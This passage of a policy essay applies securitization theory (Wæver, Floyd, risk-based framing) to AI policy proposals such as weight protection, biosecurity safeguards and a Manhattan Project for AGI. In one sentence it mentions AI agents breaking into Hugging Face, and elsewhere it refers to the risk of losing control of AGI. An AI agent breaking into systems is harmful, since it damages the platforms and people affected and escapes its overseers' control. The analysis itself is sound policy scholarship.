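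It is less certain that security institutions are hard to leave. An agency's control over a subject may last longer than any rule it issues, though advocates can cite the Defense Production Act requirement, which vanished in a day, as evidence that security measures are easy to drop. The civilian center in the Commerce Department could publish its results until security officials told it to stop, and those officials have no obvious reason to give the work back. Leaving can also harm a supplier, as when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing two military uses. Six months under the June order is too short to show what a future president could undo, but the NSA's role in testing has already outlasted one president. Biden directed the agency in a 2024 memorandum to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and Trump replaced that memorandum but gave the agency a larger role.

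## When would a security framing of AI be justified?

Whether the NSA's growing role in testing AI is good depends on when governments should treat a danger as a security matter. Ole Wæver, who developed securitization theory, thinks treating dangers this way is usually a mistake. Rita Floyd, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, has worked out conditions under which it is permissible. Other scholars prefer managing risks to fighting enemies. Each position gives different reasons to accept or reject proposals for AI.

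### Wæver's case for less security

Wæver disagrees with the common assumption that more security is better than less. On his account, a country has security when it faces a threat and has a response to it, and insecurity when it faces a threat and has no response. It would be better off if nobody thought of the matter as a threat. France today, for example, feels neither secure nor insecure about a German invasion, because the question no longer comes up.

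Floyd's *Symposium introduction*, part of a journal discussion of her work, quotes Wæver's list of the drawbacks he thought inevitable when an issue is treated as a security matter: officials argue from necessity, the range of choices narrows, and a smaller elite gains power. People in office can also use the security label for their own ends, and Wæver doubted that anyone could easily prevent this.

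Calling a problem a security threat also affects how states respond to it. Wæver collected warnings from writers on the environment, and most of these warnings apply to AI. Richard Moss argued that the centralized response a state uses against an armed attack is usually a poor way to deal with global environmental problems. Daniel Deudney thought the idea of the nation was so closely tied to war that appeals to it would bring "us vs. them" thinking. Looking abroad for threats also distracts a country from its own contribution to the problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for instance, belonged to an American company.

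Wæver's alternative was to turn threats into challenges, a phrase he took from Egbert Jahn, so that people could handle them by ordinary means. For the environment, he cited Barry Buzan, who preferred making producers and consumers pay for the damage they cause over giving the state emergency powers. The equivalent for AI would be liability, insurance and audits.

The presumption against a security framing allows exceptions. Wæver took it for granted that a state needs an army if a foreign one crosses its border, but he gave no rule for deciding which other dangers are serious enough to justify a security response. Ian Loader, a criminologist who took part in the discussion of Floyd's book, complains that critics of securitization tend to assume the response was excessive without showing it. Floyd thinks the COVID-19 pandemic unsettled the belief that desecuritization is morally superior,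 since lockdowns were exceptional measures that appear to have saved lives. Lewis-Jones, writing about nuclear weapons, argues that efforts to protect humanity will fail unless states see them as serving their own national security, so dropping the language of national security could remove states' reason to act.

### Floyd's conditions

In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Floyd observes that the public sometimes wants exceptional protection and also distrusts it, with good reason. The book begins with two events in 2013. In May, two men murdered a soldier, Lee Rigby, on a London street, and critics asked why the security services, which had known of both men for years, had not stopped them. Two weeks later, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showing that American and British agencies had access to millions of emails and chats held by companies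 such as Google and Facebook. The documents caused a public outcry.

To help people judge particular cases, she adapted the centuries-old just war tradition, which asks when a war is justified and how armies should fight it. Her theory has eleven conditions and applies only to measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence they risk.

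| Stage | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | A real and sufficiently probable threat to the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals |
| Starting | Just referent | What officials protect must serve basic human needs, and a state must also respect the needs of outsiders |
| Starting | Right intention | Officials sincerely aim to protect what they say they are protecting |
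| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good is greater than the expected harm |
| Starting | Chance of success | Exceptional measures are more likely to work than less harmful ones |
| Conduct | Proportionality | The measures address only the threat that prompted them |
| Conduct | Necessity | The measures are effective and risk the least overall harm possible |
| Conduct | Discrimination | Officials respect certain human rights |
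| Ending | Timing | Unjust measures end immediately, and just ones end when the threat and any related new threats are gone |
| Ending | Action | Officials stop the measures and the security language, ideally with a public announcement |
| Ending | Long-term aim | Officials repair the damage so that the emergency does not return |

*The Morality of Security* includes the right to life and freedom from torture and arbitrary detention among the rights that officials must respect. A government that meets the conditions for starting securitization is allowed to act but does not have to. Floyd thinks it has a duty to act only when ordinary politics has failed to remove the threat. Her later book *The Duty to Secure*, reviewed in Law & Liberty's *Security's Mission Creep*, is about that duty. She accepts that her standard is so high that there may be no real case that meets it.

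Floyd departs most from Wæver by requiring the threat to be real. Rataj, in a university thesis, objects that this underestimates how uncertain governments are about each other's capabilities and intentions. Floyd partly allows for this by judging an action on the evidence available at the time, so a government can be justified and still turn out to be wrong. But with AI, experts who look at the same evidence disagree about whether the threat exists.

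Loader doubts that officials in an emergency would stop to work through a list of conditions, or admit that they were securitizing anything. Floyd answers that there is usually some time. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with symptoms to stay at home and the start of the legal lockdown. AI policy tends to allow more time than that. Floyd also hopes that journalists and voters will use the conditions to hold officials to account, as many people used ideas about just war to criticize the invasion of Iraq.

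### Managing risk without an enemy

An example from the scholar Paul Roe illustrates the case for risk-based framing, which manages a lasting danger through precaution and regulation. If young people are burgling homes in a city, the police can arrest them, homeowners can install alarms and cameras, or the city can open youth centers that teach job skills. Alarms work without anyone knowing who the next burglar will be. Similarly, AI safety standards can protect people from criminals, foreign spies and the developer's own mistakes without requiring a government to name an enemy, so a rival could adopt the same standards without admitting to anything.

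Roe's other example is Switzerland, whose large army of reservists makes the country hard to invade but does not threaten its neighbors. This kind of preparation is also less likely to start a race.

The main objection, which comes from studies of counterterrorism, is that precaution can be as violent as a fight against a named enemy. *Governing terrorism through risk* (Aradau and van Munster, 2007) starts from a danger that is both catastrophic and impossible to calculate. After the September 11 attacks, governments concluded that they had to prevent the next attack whatever it took. Since they could not know where it would come from, they tried to know everything, through surveillance, intelligence and the profiling of whole populations. Aradau and van Munster see the same precautionary reasoning in Britain's indefinite detention of terrorism suspects and in the wars in Afghanistan and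 Iraq.

Security measures that aren't emergency powers can also last longer. In the discussion of Floyd's book, the law professor Fiona de Londras describes a UN Security Council resolution passed 17 days after the 2001 attacks. It required every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism and set up a committee to monitor them. Later rules required states to collect data on airline passengers and build biometric databases. None of these measures was a temporary emergency power, so governments never faced a date when they had to justify keeping them. Floyd concedes that her theory can't judge such measures because they fall below her threshold for exceptional ones. Corry, who prefers to keep risk and security apart, also accepts that risk politics has dangers of its own.

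*The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023) argues that security concerns are entering areas of EU regulation that used to be mainly commercial. It considers whether AI's military uses matter so much that officials should treat most AI rules as security matters, and finds the question undecided.

### How the standards judge three proposals

| Proposal | Wæver's preference | Floyd's conditions | Risk-based framing |
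|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory protection of model weights | Acceptable as ordinary industrial regulation | Encryption and audits need no special justification, but vetting by nationality probably fails | Favors common standards for all developers |
| Safeguards against AI-aided biological weapons | Acceptable as rules on products and public health | The best case for exceptional measures, if officials keep them narrow | Favors safeguards, but could make monitoring of users permanent |
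| A Manhattan Project for AGI | Opposed | Not justified on the evidence of 2024 | Usually opposed, though extreme precaution could support it |

All three standards allow a law that requires developers to encrypt their model weights, limit who can copy them and report thefts. Such a law doesn't need a security framing. The EU and California have already passed rules on protecting weights without declaring an emergency.

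Wæver's and Floyd's standards differ when the suspected thief is a foreign intelligence service. If a government responded by barring engineers born in China from working with the weights, Wæver would see this as "us vs. them" thinking. Floyd would ask whether the theft threatens the country's survival or essential character. That is doubtful for a model that rivals will match within months, but more plausible for one that could automate AI research. Even then, the ban would probably fail her necessity condition, because a rule that lets only a few people of any nationality copy the weights does less harm and also protects against an American who takes a bribe.

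The risk-based approach would choose that rule from the start. Its weakness is that a company would have to log what every employee does indefinitely. The company could later use those logs, which were meant to catch thieves, to identify a whistleblower. A legislature could prevent this by borrowing Floyd's condition that measures address only the original threat, although she wrote it for emergencies. Governments can also warn companies about particular spying methods without claiming any exceptional power, as they already do for banks and power companies.

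**Biological weapons.** Floyd gives a widespread and highly lethal infectious disease as an example of when emergency measures seem permissible, so an engineered pandemic would clearly qualify. It is harder to show that AI makes one sufficiently probable. The five cases of suspicious use that Anthropic described in September 2026 suggest that some people may be trying, but they do not show that anyone would have succeeded.

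The government does not have to settle whether a security framing is justified before requiring most safeguards. Most people would accept a model that refuses to help design a virus, or a company that checks who is ordering synthetic DNA. Ordinary product regulation can require both, just as it already restricts who can buy dangerous chemicals. Wæver would have little objection to these safeguards, and the risk-based approach supports them because they also make accidents less likely.

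Secrecy and monitoring are harder to justify. Classified testing probably meets Floyd's necessity condition, since publishing the test would help an attacker, and it is the part of biosecurity that most needs a security agency. A rule that made AI companies pass users' conversations to intelligence officials would be much closer to the surveillance that Snowden revealed. Floyd would allow it only if the threat were probable enough, nothing less harmful would work, and officials used the conversations for no other purpose. The risk-based approach has no such limit built in, so officials who already scan conversations for dangerous biology could easily add illegal drugs and then political protest, calling each addition a small extension of an existing program. Floyd's standard gives users the strictest protection here because it treats monitoring as exceptional.

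In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission's top annual recommendation to Congress was a Manhattan Project-style program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the secretary of defense would give the work the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which moves a project's orders to the front of suppliers' queues. Congress has not created the program.

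Floyd's theory can apply even though contracts and priority ratings are ordinary legal tools. Her definition also covers conduct that most reasonable people would reject because of the harm it risks, and a deliberate race to build a machine that its makers might not control fits that description.

The proposal must first meet her condition of a real threat. Chinese domination of the United States would count, since she includes threats to a political order's essential character. But the commission gave little evidence that Beijing was racing to build AGI, and China's published plans suggest otherwise. The proposal also has trouble meeting the condition that a state respect the needs of outsiders, because people in every country would bear the risk of losing control of AGI while only Americans would have a say.

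An example with invented numbers shows how her other conditions work. Suppose that if the United States does nothing, China gains a decisive military lead through AI in 10 of 100 possible futures. A crash program would reduce this to 6, and ordinary measures, such as protecting model weights and working with allies, would reduce it to 7. But the crash program would also cause a disaster, such as a war or a loss of control over AI, in 2 other futures.

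The program would prevent four disasters and cause two, so it would meet the proportionality condition for starting. It would also meet the condition on success, because it would be more likely than ordinary measures to stop China. Yet it would leave eight disasters, compared with seven under ordinary measures. Only the necessity condition, which requires the least overall harm, would rule it out, and Floyd applies that condition to officials' conduct after they have decided to act. Anyone who uses her theory to judge a race should ask about overall harm before the race starts, because it may be hard to stop.

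Floyd would require officials to stop when the original threat is gone, but she lets them continue if related new threats appear. The original Manhattan Project outlasted the German threat that had prompted it, and in 1945 officials could have pointed to Japan and then to the Soviet Union as reasons to continue. An AGI program could move from one rival to the next in the same way.

Wæver's simpler objections are that the program would put a technology used throughout civilian life under military priorities and that officials could call its critics a danger to the nation. Someone applying the risk-based approach as Corry describes it would also reject the program, because it acts against a rival rather than on the conditions that make AI dangerous. But the precautionary reasoning that Aradau and van Munster describe could support it. If Chinese AGI is a catastrophe that the United States must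 avoid whatever the consequences, then even a small chance of it justifies racing. The invasion of Iraq rested partly on similar reasoning. According to Roe, its supporters feared Saddam Hussein himself and also feared that his weapons might reach terrorists whom nobody could yet identify.

Congress can pursue better science, cheaper computing and a stronger economy through research budgets, without a security framing. Only the demand to reach AGI before China depended on that framing. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the Energy Department's laboratories to speed up scientific research with AI. He borrowed the commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project to describe the program's urgency, although the program does not try to build AGI first.
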